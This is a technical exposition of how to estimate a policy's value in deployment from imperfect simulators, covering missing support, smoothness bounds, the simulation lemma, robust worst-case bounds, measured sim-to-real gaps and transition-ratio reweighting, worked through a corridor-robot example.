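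Similar situations often have similar outcomes. Khan and colleagues formalise this as a smoothness assumption, the *Lipschitz* condition, under which the expected outcomes in two situations differ by at most L times the distance between them. The lower bound on the expected outcome in an unsupported situation is then the highest value of "predicted outcome minus L times distance" over all supported situations.

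In the corridor example, suppose the tester rates floors from 0 to 1 for slipperiness and the wet floor is 0.3 away from the dry one. With L = 1, the success rate on the wet floor must be at least 0.737 − 0.3 = 0.437, and V_dep must be at least 0.722. Both bounds are wrong, because the robot succeeds on only 20 per cent of wet crossings, which requires an L of about 1.8. With L = 2, the lower bound on V_dep is valid but less than a percentage point higher than the assumption-free one.

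The choice of L therefore determines the result, but the data can show only that L is too small, never that it is large enough. L must be at least as large as the steepest rate of change in the supported region, and outcomes may change more abruptly outside it, as when a wheel loses its grip. In an experiment by Khan and colleagues on a yeast data set, larger samples showed that L = 1 was too small. Their fitted model was compatible with that value in 78.5 per cent of samples of 1,000 and in essentially none of 3,000 or more.

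The bounds also depend on the distance measure. Khan and colleagues warn that most points in a space with very many dimensions are far apart, which makes the bounds loose. This is likely to be a problem for policies that act on camera images or text, unless the tester can describe the situations with a few relevant numbers.

Assuming smoothness can narrow the bounds a great deal in a favourable case. Khan and colleagues used a record of visits to Yahoo's front page, where the site had chosen featured articles at random. They kept a subset of the visits to imitate a more selective policy, which showed only the more promising half of the articles to users who seemed unlikely to click. They then evaluated policies that showed all articles to more of these users. Between 4.3 and 16.8 per cent of cases had no support. With L = 1, the bounds were 74 to 92 per cent narrower than those based only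 on the limits of the outcome. The researchers could also estimate the policies' values directly from the full record, which included the discarded visits. Compared with these estimates, a fitted model without bounds gave values that were too high.

Khan and colleagues suggest working out how smooth the outcomes would have to be for the policy to meet its target, and then judging whether that is plausible, rather than committing to one L in advance. For a required success rate of 0.72 in the corridor, L would have to be below about 1.1. An engineer could reject this bound by knowing how the robot's wheels behave on water, but not from the simulated runs alone.

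The tester can also fit a model to the supported situations and use its predictions for the others. Sachdeva and colleagues show that the bias is then the model's average error on the unsupported cases multiplied by their probability. Suppose a model fitted to floors from dry to slightly damp predicts a success rate of 0.60 on a wet floor. The estimate is then 0.730, which is too high by 0.020, the 0.05 probability of a wet floor times the model's error of 0.40. Plain weighting does better here because the true rate happens to be closer to zero than to 0.60.

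*Doubly robust* estimators, which combine a fitted model with importance weights, do not solve this problem. They use recorded results to correct the model's predictions, but unsupported actions have no recorded results, so the predictions for those actions remain uncorrected. When Sachdeva and colleagues withheld more and more input features from the reward model, the policies they trained with model-based methods, including the doubly robust one, became substantially worse.

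In a related approach, Le Pham Van and colleagues create artificial data between the two environments by taking weighted averages of the states, actions and rewards in simulated and real transitions. These data fill part of the unsupported region, and policies trained on them outperformed policies trained with importance weighting in most of the twelve test settings. But the researchers acknowledge that an average of two possible transitions may be impossible in the target environment. For example, a state halfway between standing and lying on the floor is not a useful prediction of either. The experiments used the artificial data only to train policies, not to evaluate a fixed one.

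**Continuity at the edge.** Narita and colleagues show that continuity alone supports conclusions only at the edge of what the data cover. They studied an online marketplace that used a deterministic rule to decide which customers received a coupon. Customers just above and just below the cut-off are almost alike, so comparing them reveals the coupon's effect at the cut-off, but not for customers far from it. Narita and colleagues extend the estimate to those customers by assuming that the effect is the same for everyone. If that is false, the estimate applies only to customers near the cut-off, which may still be good enough for evaluating a small change to the rule. Likewise, a simulator that covers floors up to a certain dampness can give the success rate at that limit but not on a flooded floor.

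### Getting the missing data, or avoiding the missing situations

Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, conclude that logged data alone generally cannot remove the bias when much of the support is missing. One exception is when the data are sufficient to learn a correct reward model for every action. They propose using the log for the actions it covers and gathering new data only on the others.

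Targeted trials can give a much more accurate estimate than the same number of ordinary trials. Twenty real crossings on a wet floor would measure the success rate of 0.2 with a typical error of 0.09. Since wet floors make up only 5 per cent of crossings, this adds a typical error of 0.0045 to the estimate for deployment. Twenty ordinary real crossings would include one wet floor on average, and an estimate based on them would have a typical error of 0.10. The comparison assumes that the simulator is exactly right about dry floors and that the team knows which situation is missing from the simulator and can create it. Spilling water in a corridor is easy, but a team may not know that its simulator lacks glare, or may be unable to stage an encounter with a child safely.

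The other option is to change the deployment. One of Sachdeva and colleagues' remedies forbids the policy from taking any action that the log does not support. The robot would then stay out of the corridor when the floor is wet. The figure of 0.737 would be correct for the crossings it attempts, provided that someone or something reliably recognises a wet floor, but the robot would no longer serve 5 per cent of requests. This remedy performed poorly in Sachdeva and colleagues' experiments, and they suspect that it often ruled out the best action.

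### Support that is close to zero

If the developers add wet floors to the simulator, but only in one run out of 10,000, support is full and the plain weighted estimate has no bias. Yet a batch of 1,000 runs has a 90 per cent chance of containing no wet floor, in which case plain weighting still typically gives about 0.70 and self-normalised weighting about 0.737, as they did before the change. A wet run has a weight of 500, so a single successful one raises the plain estimate by 0.5, to about 1.2. These rare high estimates bring the average over all possible batches up to the correct 0.710, but hardly any batch comes near that figure by correctly measuring performance on wet floors.

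A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one wet floor requires about 30,000 runs. In a batch without wet floors, the mean weight is about 0.95 rather than 1. This is a warning that something is missing, but it does not show whether the simulator never produces that situation or just did not produce it in this batch. The mean weight can also be unreliable. Under Sachdeva and colleagues' general guarantee, the number of records needed grows with the inverse square of the smallest probability in the log. If that probability is 0.01, estimating the unsupported share to within 0.02 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 46 million records. This is the worst case, and the actual number may be much lower.

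Small probabilities cause further trouble when the tester has to estimate the weights from data. Katdare and colleagues prove a bound on the estimated ratio's squared error, and this bound grows in proportion to the largest true ratio. That ratio is 500 here and would be infinite if the simulator had no wet floors.

Near-zero support is much easier to repair than missing support when the tester controls the scenarios, because the tester can oversample a rare condition such as a wet floor. If the simulator has no model of water, the tester first has to add one and check that it is accurate.

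### Two simulators with slightly different friction

Comparing the supports of two environments shows whether they can produce the same events, but it is not always a good guide to whether they give a policy the same value. For example, two deterministic simulators might model a robot that moves by pushing off at two metres per second and sliding to a halt, with a friction coefficient of 0.30 in the first simulator and 0.31 in the second. By the usual formula for sliding distance, speed² / (2 × friction × 9.81), each push carries the robot 68.0 centimetres in the first and 65.8 in the second.

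The same push from the same spot never ends in the same place in both simulators, so each simulator assigns probability zero to every move in the other. If the second simulator stands for deployment, all of its transitions are unsupported. Importance weights are useless, and the bounds on the success rate run from 0 to 1. Le Pham Van and colleagues give a formula that limits the gap under full support, but it relies on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, which is infinite here. Their version for deficient support adds a term for the value of the unsupported transitions in deployment, which here is the quantity the tester wants to know.

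Adding randomness would restore the support, but reweighting would still be impractical. If the length of each slide were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, either simulator could produce any slide the other could. But the weights multiply over ten pushes, so the effective sample size would be only about 0.5 per cent of the number of runs.

After ten pushes without randomness, the robot has travelled 6.80 metres in one simulator and 6.58 in the other. If the corridor is 6.5 metres long, the robot succeeds in both, and the gap in value is zero even though the simulators share no support. The two simulators are similar under distances that measure how far apart the stopping points are, not just whether they coincide. Even then, the effect on the value depends on the reward, because in a 6.7-metre corridor the robot always arrives in the first simulator and never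 in the second.

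## Errors in the simulator's dynamics and rewards

A simulator can contain every situation that occurs in deployment and still get the consequences of an action wrong. It may put the chance of a fall at 0.01 when the real chance is 0.03, or predict that a robot will slide 68.0 centimetres when it slides 65.8. Engineers can often measure such one-step errors, and many are small. But a policy's value depends on many steps, so the tester has to work out how much small errors at each step can change the result of a whole run.

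*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits the error in the expected reward at a given time into response error, where the simulator predicts the wrong reward even in the right states, and state-displacement error, where its earlier mistakes have led the run into the wrong states. Displacement makes errors compound. If a simulator leaves out a sideways drift of two centimetres per step, the simulated robot is 40 centimetres away from the real one after twenty steps, and its policy is reacting to the wrong surroundings.

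Compounding errors are a particular concern with learned simulators, which use each prediction as the starting point for the next. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report that some researchers therefore run their models for fewer than ten steps at a time. Such short runs can be enough to train a policy, but a tester estimating its success rate on a hundred-step task has to simulate all hundred steps. A model that predicts many steps at once avoids feeding its own predictions back in. However, Luo and colleagues note that dynamics over many steps can be much more complex, so each prediction may be less accurate.

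### The simulation lemma

The standard bound on the accumulated error is the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in their 2002 work on how agents should explore. It applies to a policy run in two environments that have the same states and actions, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ.

Let ε_R be the largest difference between the two environments' expected rewards in any state. For the transitions, take one state, add up the absolute differences between the two environments' probabilities for every possible next state, and call the largest such total ε_T. This total is known as the L1 distance. In the corridor, the robot stays upright with probability 0.99 in the simulator and 0.97 in deployment, and falls with probability 0.01 and 0.03, so ε_T is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. The lemma is

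|V_dep − V_sur| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ · ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

Roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps matter, for example 100 if γ is 0.99. The lemma multiplies a reward error by this number and a transition error by about half the square of this number. Luo and colleagues conclude that reward errors are less severe.

The usual proof relies on the fact that the value of a state is the next reward plus γ times the average value of the state that follows. Let D be the largest difference between the two environments' values for any state. The next reward contributes at most ε_R to it. The next states may also occur in different proportions. At worst, a probability of ε_T/2 moves from a state with the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), to a state worth nothing, which contributes γ · ε_T / (2(1 − γ)). Finally, the two environments may disagree about the value of the same next state, by at most D, which contributes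 γ · D. Together,

D ≤ ε_R + γ · ε_T / (2(1 − γ)) + γ · D

Moving γ · D to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma.

With γ = 0.99, ε_T = 0.04 and no reward error, the middle term is 1.98 and the bound is 198. This bound is correct but uninformative, because a policy that earns at most 1 per step can't have a value above 100, and the two values therefore can't differ by more than 100.

### A tight bound from the overlap

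Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the excess to the recursion used to derive the bound. At every time step, the recursion counts another 2 per cent of the probability as misplaced, as if none had been misplaced earlier. The total reaches 100 per cent after 50 steps and continues to grow.

Their proof bounds the *overlap* between the distributions that the two environments produce. The overlap is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities, and it equals one minus half the L1 distance. For one step in the corridor it is 0.97 + 0.01 = 0.98. At each further step, at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the existing overlap remains, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ. In the corridor, this lower bound is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 per cent, after 50 steps, and it never falls below zero.

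In the overlapping part, the two environments' rewards differ by at most ε_R. In the rest, the difference can be as large as 1. Adding this up over all steps gives

|V_dep − V_sur| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

For the same numbers as before, the bound is 100 − 1/0.0298 = 66.4 instead of 198.

Lobel and Parr also show that the bound cannot be made smaller under these conditions, because the values in one pair of environments differ by exactly that amount. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step forever in the first environment, so that its value is 100. In the second, it breaks down with probability 0.02 per step and then earns nothing, so its value is 33.6. The transition error acts like a lower discount factor. For very small errors, the older and newer bounds are almost equal. With ε_T = 0.0004, they are 1.98 and 1.94.

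### The bounds in the corridor

The corridor has no discount and only one reward, for completing the tenth step. The success rates in the simulator and in deployment can therefore differ by at most 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.183, the bound on how much probability the two distributions no longer share after ten steps. Adding up the one-step errors gives a looser bound, 10 × 0.02 = 0.20. The actual difference is 0.167. If the robot never fell in the simulator and fell with probability 0.02 per step in deployment, ε_T would be the same and the difference would equal the first bound, 0.183.

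The bounds are close to the true values here partly because the corridor is short. In the next table, the two fall rates stay the same and the corridor length varies. The linear bound is capped at 1 because two success rates cannot differ by more than that.

| Steps | Success rate in simulator | Success rate in deployment | Difference | Overlap bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.737 | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.20 |
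| 50 | 0.605 | 0.218 | 0.387 | 0.636 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.048 | 0.318 | 0.867 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

Both bounds rise with the number of steps, but the actual difference grows and then shrinks, because in a very long corridor the robot eventually falls in both environments. A small difference on a very hard task is therefore weak evidence of an accurate simulator, as is a small difference on a very easy one.

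### When the bound is far larger than the gap

Even the tight bound describes the worst pair of environments with a given one-step error, so the error for a particular pair may be much smaller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) measured how loose the older lemma is on a small problem in which an engine's owner estimates the transition probabilities from data and decides when to replace the engine. With 25 observations per state and action, the average error in the value was 0.50 and the average bound was 14.0. With 5,000 observations, the figures were 0.036 and 1.02. The bound shrank at the right rate but was about 28 times too large in both cases.

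One reason is that errors can cancel. Suppose the simulated robot has a 0.05 chance of falling at each step in the first half of the ten-step corridor and a 0.01 chance in the second half, while the real chance is 0.03 throughout. The simulator is wrong by two percentage points at every step, so the overlap bound is again 0.183. But the simulated success rate is 0.95⁵ × 0.99⁵ = 0.736, less than 0.2 percentage points from the real 0.737. This agreement disappears if the robot only has to deliver a parcel halfway along the corridor, where the simulated success rate is 0.774 and the real rate is 0.859.

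The simulator may also be wrong in places the policy never goes. Suppose it models a staircase behind a side door as flat floor. A robot that drives through the door always falls in deployment and never in the simulator, so ε_T takes its largest possible value of 2 and the bound becomes useless. The policy that always moves forward never uses the door, so its gap does not change.

Some simulator errors don't change the value of any policy. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) give the example of a television showing static in the background of a room in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. A simulator that omits the static predicts the next image badly, but every policy has the same value in the simulator as in the real room.

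Luo and colleagues give a version of the lemma that instead uses the average error over recorded transitions, which is easier to measure than the maximum over all states and actions. Their bound has a second term that grows quickly with the difference between the tested policy and the policy that collected the data. With γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.0001 between the two policies adds 283 to the bound, when the highest possible value is 100. In practice, the average is therefore informative mainly when the tested policy, or one almost identical to it, collected the data.

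### Distances between states

All the bounds so far are useless for the two sliding robots, because the overlap is zero after one step. The *Wasserstein distance* handles this case better. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For slides of 68.0 and 65.8 centimetres, it is 2.2 centimetres.

Whether this difference grows depends on the dynamics. An environment is *K-Lipschitz* if two runs that start a distance d apart and take the same action are at most K · d apart one step later. Luo and colleagues describe a 2018 result by Asadi and colleagues for a fixed sequence of actions. If ε is the largest one-step Wasserstein distance and K is the smaller of the two environments' constants, each step adds at most ε and multiplies the existing distance by at most K. After n steps the distance is at most

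ε · (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

For the sliding robots, K is 1, because moving the starting point by a centimetre moves the stopping point by a centimetre. After ten pushes the bound is 22 centimetres, which equals the actual difference. If the surroundings pulled the robot back towards a fixed line, with K = 0.8, the bound would be 10 centimetres. With K = 1.2, it would be 57 centimetres.

A bound on distance limits the gap in value only if nearby states have similar values. If the reward is the distance travelled, the gap is at most 0.22 metres. If the reward is 1 for reaching the end of a 6.7-metre corridor and 0 otherwise, two robots that stop a centimetre apart can receive different rewards, and here the true gap is −1. Randomness smooths out this threshold. With the standard deviation of 3 centimetres per push from the earlier example, the success rates become 0.85 and 0.10. The success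 rate then changes by at most 4.2 percentage points per centimetre, which gives a Lipschitz bound of 0.92 on the difference. This bound is correct but of little help in deciding whether to deploy the robot.

The policy matters too, because it chooses different actions in different states. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a bound for deterministic environments that includes this effect. It requires

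γ · L_f · (1 + L_π) < 1

where L_f measures how strongly the next state depends on the current state and action, and L_π how strongly the action depends on the state. With γ = 0.99 and L_f = 1, L_π must stay below about 0.01, so the policy may hardly react to its position at all. The condition uses only the size of the reaction, not its direction. A robot that steers back to the middle of the corridor therefore counts as amplifying errors, although its steering reduces them.

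Contact is the clearest case in which the Lipschitz assumption fails. A robot arm that clears the edge of a shelf by a millimetre carries on, but one that is a millimetre lower hits the shelf and drops its load, so the Lipschitz constant is extremely large or doesn't exist. Dann and colleagues' benchmark tasks include foot contacts and rebounds at joint limits, which they list among the dynamics that are hard to model. A tester can still use the Lipschitz bound between contacts, but has to measure the contacts separately.

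### Traffic that does not react

A simulator can match its data perfectly and still have the wrong dynamics for the policy under test. For example, developers can test a self-driving car in a replay of recorded traffic, where the car replaces one of the recorded vehicles. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does.

If the tested car brakes harder than the original driver did, the vehicle behind may run into it in the replay, although a real driver would usually have braked as well. Suppose the tested car brakes harder in 50 of 1,000 replayed trips and is hit from behind in 20 of them. If real drivers would have hit it only once, the replay gives a crash rate of 2 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. The replay can also underestimate the crash rate. A car that hesitates at every junction may provoke the driver behind into overtaking dangerously, but this never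 happens in the replay.

Checking the replay against the recordings would not reveal the problem, because a car that drives exactly like the original driver meets the same traffic, so the measured error is zero. The error appears only where the tested car behaves differently. Replay therefore tends to be most accurate for policies that imitate the recorded drivers, and it can rank them above a better policy that drives differently.

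In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024) give other agents' reactions to a newly deployed policy as one reason the environment may change. In a driving simulator, developers can replace recorded traffic with a model of drivers who react to the new car. Errors in the modeled reactions then become part of the dynamics error, and recordings of human traffic contain no reactions to the new car.

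### A success checker that rewards the wrong outcome

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) adds a separate term for mistakes in scoring. For a task of H steps with a total reward between 0 and 1,

|V_dep − V_sur| ≤ ε_eval + min(1, H · ε_sim)

where ε_sim is the one-step transition error (half the L1 distance) and ε_eval is the average error of the program that scores the simulated runs.

Suppose the corridor robot carries a parcel and the simulator counts a success whenever the robot completes the tenth step. In both environments, the robot arrives without the parcel in one out of ten completed crossings. The users count only delivered parcels, so the value in deployment is 0.9 × 0.737 = 0.664, but the simulated score is still 0.904. The scoring error accounts for 0.090 of the 0.241 difference, and the error in the dynamics accounts for 0.150.

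Even with perfect dynamics, the simulated score would be 0.737, which is 0.074 too high. Real trials may not reveal this error. If the team scores them with the same rule, it will measure a success rate of 0.737 in deployment and attribute the whole gap to the floor.

A scoring error is often easier to measure than a dynamics error, because a person may be able to recognise it in a recording of a simulated run. Someone who watches 100 such recordings and notes which successes were false can estimate the scoring error of 0.090 with a typical error of about 0.03. This requires no real robot, provided the simulator models the parcel at all.

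### The worst value over a set of plausible dynamics

Bennett and colleagues ask how low the policy's value could be if the real dynamics differ from the observed ones by a limited amount. They assume that the *transition ratio*, the probability of a next state in deployment divided by its probability in the observed environment, lies between 1/Λ and Λ for every transition. The analyst chooses Λ. This approach needs only a limit on the ratios, whereas reweighting simulated transitions would require an estimate of each one.

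To compute the worst case in each state, the analyst adds the average of the next states' values, weighted by 1/Λ, to their average over the worst 1/(Λ + 1) of outcomes, weighted by 1 − 1/Λ. For the corridor with Λ = 3, the worst quarter consists of the falls, which are 1 per cent of all outcomes, and another 24 per cent in which the robot stays upright, so the robot stays upright in 96 per cent of that quarter. The worst-case chance of staying upright in one step is ⅓ × 0.99 + ⅔ × 0.96 = 0.97, and over ten steps it is 0.97¹⁰ = 0.737.

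| Λ | Chance of a fall per step | Lowest value | Highest value | Includes the true 0.737? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.904 | 0.904 | No |
| 2 | 0.005 to 0.02 | 0.817 | 0.951 | No |
| 3 | 0.0033 to 0.03 | 0.737 | 0.967 | Just |
| 5 | 0.002 to 0.05 | 0.599 | 0.980 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.001 to 0.10 | 0.349 | 0.990 | Yes |

The analyst also has to estimate the worst case from a limited number of recorded transitions. This is harder than ordinary evaluation, even if the tested policy collected the data, because the policy would visit different states in the worst environment. Bennett and colleagues combine an estimate of the worst-case values with an estimate of how often the policy would visit each state. They subtract 1.64 standard errors to get a 95 per cent lower confidence bound. On an artificial problem with 20,000 recorded transitions, the combined estimate had a lower mean squared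 error than either estimate alone for each value of Λ they tried. At Λ = 8, its error was 0.0057, compared with 0.0062 using only the values and 0.053 using only the visit frequencies.

The confidence bound accounts for the limited data but not for a badly chosen Λ. Simulated transitions cannot show how wrong the simulator is, so Λ has to be chosen using engineering knowledge or real steps. Suppose the team runs 23 real crossings, totalling 200 steps, and the robot succeeds in 17 and falls in 6. With 95 per cent confidence, the real chance of a fall is at most about 0.058 per step, which corresponds to Λ = 5.8 and a value of at least 0.55.

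The success count alone, 17 out of 23, also gives a lower limit of about 0.55, so the set of dynamics adds nothing for this policy in this corridor. The set's advantage is that the team can apply the same limit to a longer corridor or a different policy without new trials, as long as the limit is still valid there. For a single policy, a few real trials can be more useful when combined with many simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses this combination to construct confidence intervals.

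The guarantee fails if a real transition ratio lies outside the limits in even one relevant state. It also fails if a real transition has zero probability in the simulator, because multiplying zero by Λ leaves it at zero. The guarantee also assumes that hidden influences vary independently from step to step. A worn wheel that affects the whole crossing violates this assumption, and Bennett and colleagues cite a result that such persistent influences can change the value by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

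The set may also be too conservative. It allows worst-case dynamics in every state at once, even when no single cause could produce all of them. For example, a floor that is more slippery than expected makes braking worse but may make turning on the spot easier.

### Probabilistic bounds on the measured gap

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measure one-step errors on the robot itself. They drive it to a random position, give it a random command and compare its resulting position with the model's prediction. They repeat this N times and take the largest difference as the bound.

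Suppose more than a fraction ε of all possible differences were larger than the largest of the N measured. Each measurement would then have had a chance of less than 1 − ε of missing these larger differences, and the probability of all N missing them would be below (1 − ε)ᴺ. For N = 600 and ε = 0.005, this is 0.049. Six hundred measurements are therefore enough to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 99.5 per cent of new differences will be no larger than the largest one so far. With 100 measurements, the share falls to 97 per cent at the same confidence.

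Akella and colleagues tried this on a four-legged robot and on small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech. In both cases the model was a simple formula for a vehicle that drives and turns. For the wheeled robots, the largest of 600 differences was 0.198, in a combined measure of position and heading. A total of 2,400 measurements confirmed that this was above the 99.5th percentile.

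They then added a random disturbance of up to this size to every simulated step and tested controllers in random obstacle layouts. Once a controller had passed in simulation, they used it on the robots without further tuning. All 40 runs with the wheeled robots and all 10 with the four-legged robot succeeded. These results are encouraging, but the 40 successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 93 per cent, and the 10 successes with a rate as low as 74 per cent.

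The guarantee covers one step, but the robots in the simulated tests had up to 200 steps per run. If each step independently stays within the bound with probability 0.995, all 200 do so with probability 0.37. To be 95 per cent sure that every step in such a run stays within the bound, the team would need an ε of about 0.00025 and some 12,000 measurements. An occasional larger error may do no harm in practice, but then the argument for safety rests on that assumption rather than on the theorem.

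Random disturbances can also be milder than the real error. The second sliding robot stops 2.2 centimetres short at every push. If a tester adds a random disturbance of up to 2.2 centimetres either way to each push in the first simulator, the disturbances mostly cancel, and after ten pushes the robot is typically 4 centimetres from its undisturbed position. The simulated robot reaches the end of the 6.7-metre corridor in about 99 per cent of runs, whereas the real robot never does. A tester can avoid this by searching for the worst disturbance within the bound instead of drawing one at random.

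The theorem requires independent measurements from a fixed distribution. Akella and colleagues try to make the measurements independent by letting the robot follow each random command for a while before the next measurement. The distribution changes if the battery runs down or someone waxes the floor. It also changes if the policy spends most of its time in states that the random measurements rarely reached, such as tight turns next to a wall.

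A single error bound for all states is often too cautious for some of them. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, fit a bound that varies with the state and the command. They measure the error at a grid of states, averaging over repeated runs, and add one margin for the states between grid points and another for sampling error. An earlier method assumed that the same command always has the same effect. Sangeerth and colleagues ran a controller based on that method 1,000 times from the same starting point in Gazebo, a simulator with random noise, and 44 runs ended in a collision.

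The margin between grid points depends on Lipschitz constants, which Sangeerth and colleagues propose to estimate from data. As with the smoothness bounds for missing situations, there is no way to confirm from data that such a constant is large enough. The method compares a mathematical model with a detailed simulator rather than a real robot, so the result extends to deployment only if the simulator is close to reality, which the paper assumes.

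### Fitting the simulator to the policies that expose it

Developers usually fit a learned simulator by minimising its average prediction error. Dann and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target, because a small average can hide a large error in the few transitions that decide a policy's value. They propose to choose the simulator that minimises the largest gap over a whole class of policies:

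min over simulators of max over policies of |V_dep − V_sur|

Finding the policy with the largest gap is difficult, so Dann and colleagues replace it with a more familiar problem, which they call the *Error-MDP*. It keeps the real environment's dynamics but changes the reward, which is higher in states where the simulator's next-state prediction is further off in Wasserstein distance. If values are Lipschitz with constant L_v, the largest gap is at most γ · L_v times the best value that any policy can achieve in the Error-MDP. An ordinary learning algorithm can search for a policy that achieves this best value, and the researchers then collect new real data in the states it visits.

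In a simple test, an agent had to pass through a gap in a wall, where a strong wind pushed it downwards. Random data contained too few examples from the gap, so the simulator predicted the wind badly. The method located the error, collected more data from the gap and corrected the simulator.

Dann and colleagues then used five simulated control tasks and deliberately gave the simulators few examples of contacts and other sensitive regions. Their method reduced the prediction error in those regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary fitting. For the pendulum, the error in sensitive regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081 while the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, so a tester who looked only at the average would have chosen the simulator that was less accurate in the sensitive regions. However, the comparison is biased towards the new method, which could collect additional data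 in difficult regions while the ordinary simulator had only the initial data. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of the new objective from that of better data.

In a further experiment, both methods could collect data for a million steps. Policies trained only in the new method's simulators performed close to the best possible level in all four tasks, while those from the ordinary simulators failed in three. The "real" environments were standard simulators. These experiments measured prediction errors and the performance of newly trained policies, but not how accurately the simulators estimated a given policy's value.

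The theoretical guarantee also depends on coverage. It multiplies the average error over the data by κ, an upper limit on the ratio of how often a policy visits any state and action to how often that pair appears in the data. If a policy spends 20 per cent of its time in a region that makes up 1 per cent of the data, κ is at least 20. If the policy reaches a region that is absent from the data, no finite κ exists and Dann and colleagues state that the guarantee is void.

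## Reweighting simulated transitions with deployment data

A team that already operates robots in deployment, perhaps by remote control or with an older policy, can log real transitions. Off-environment evaluation, as Katdare and colleagues define it, combines this log with a simulator. The tester estimates the transition ratio of each kind of step from the log, then uses these ratios to reweight simulated runs of the policy under test. Unlike the worst-case bounds of the previous section, this method gives a single estimate of the policy's value in deployment, even if a different policy produced the log.

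### Estimating the transition ratio

A tester can learn the ratio of two probabilities from samples without knowing either probability. If real data follow a distribution P and simulated data follow Q, Katdare and colleagues look for the function g that maximises

(average of log g over real samples) − (average of g over simulated samples)

An outcome x contributes P(x) · log g(x) − Q(x) · g(x) to this difference. The derivative with respect to g(x) is P(x)/g(x) − Q(x), which is zero when g(x) = P(x)/Q(x), so the best function is the ratio. The negative of this expression is convex in g, hence the name *convex risk minimisation*. In practice g is a neural network, and a penalty term discourages overfitting.

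The log may contain some states and actions more often than the simulated runs do, so the method trains two networks. One estimates the ratio of logged to simulated frequency for triples of state, action and next state, and the other estimates it for pairs of state and action. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives the transition ratio. Suppose that moving forward at the halfway point makes up 20 per cent of logged steps and 10 per cent of simulated ones, so the ratio for the pair is 2. Falls at that point then make up 0.6 per cent of logged steps and 0.1 per cent of simulated ones, so the ratio for the triple is 6. Dividing 6 by 2 gives 3, which equals 0.03/0.01, the ratio of the fall probabilities.

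The tester then runs the policy in the simulator and multiplies each reward by the transition ratios of all the steps up to that point. In the corridor, a fall has a ratio of 3 and a step without a fall has a ratio of 0.97/0.99. Every completed crossing therefore gets the weight (0.97/0.99)¹⁰ = 0.815, and the corrected value is

0.904 × 0.815 = 0.737

which is the true success rate in deployment. Runs that end in a fall have weights above one, but their reward is zero.

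### How errors in the ratio accumulate

Multiplying the ratios also compounds their estimation errors. If the estimated ratio for each step without a fall is 2 per cent too high, the product is too high by a factor of 1.02¹⁰ = 1.22 and the corrected value is 0.90, almost the same as the uncorrected score. If the estimate is 2 per cent too low, the corrected value is 0.60.

Small logs can easily produce such errors. In 200 real steps the robot falls six times on average, but there is a 6 per cent chance of two falls or fewer. With exactly two falls, the estimated fall rate would be 0.01, the same as in the simulator, and the method would make no correction.

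The true transition ratios average exactly one over simulated steps, which provides a partial check on the estimates. If the estimated ratio is 2 per cent too high for a step without a fall and correct for a fall, the average is 1.019 instead of one, which reveals the error. In the log with two falls, however, both estimated ratios are one, so the average is also one and the check misses the error. Katdare and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not force the networks' ratios to average one.

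The error in the estimated ratio provably shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of transitions. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data, and reducing it from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent takes 10,000 times as much. For an ordinary average, whose error shrinks as n^(−1/2), the same reductions take 4 and 100 times as much. The actual error in the ratio may shrink faster than the n^(−1/4) bound.

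The bound for the value itself also grows exponentially with the length of the run, because it contains the factor (γ/ν)ᵀ for T steps, where ν is an assumed lower limit on the ratios. With γ = 0.99 and ν = 0.5, this factor is about 900 after 10 steps and about 5 × 10²⁹ after 100. The bound is therefore too loose to be useful for the paper's experiments, which lasted 100 or 200 steps.

### Tests in simulation and on a robot arm

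In most of the experiments, a second, altered simulator served as the deployment environment, so Katdare and colleagues could measure the policy's true value. In the first task, an agent travelled across a square grid from one corner to the opposite one. Each move went in an unintended direction with probability 0.3 in the surrogate and 0.1 in deployment. The error in the estimated ratios fell as the log grew, but larger grids, up to 40 by 40 squares, needed more data.

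The corrected values in the grid were close to the true ones for policies ranging from nearly random to nearly expert. Ordinary off-policy evaluation, which reweighted the real log alone, was accurate only for policies similar to the one that collected the log. The method sometimes even did better than an estimate that used the exact ratios. Exact ratios remove the bias but not the variance that weighting adds. Even the shortest route across a 10-by-10 grid takes 18 moves, after which the effective sample size is about 4 per cent of the runs. Katdare and colleagues suspect that their estimates benefited from the missing constraint on the average ratio. If so, the advantage was an accidental result of how the ratios were fitted.

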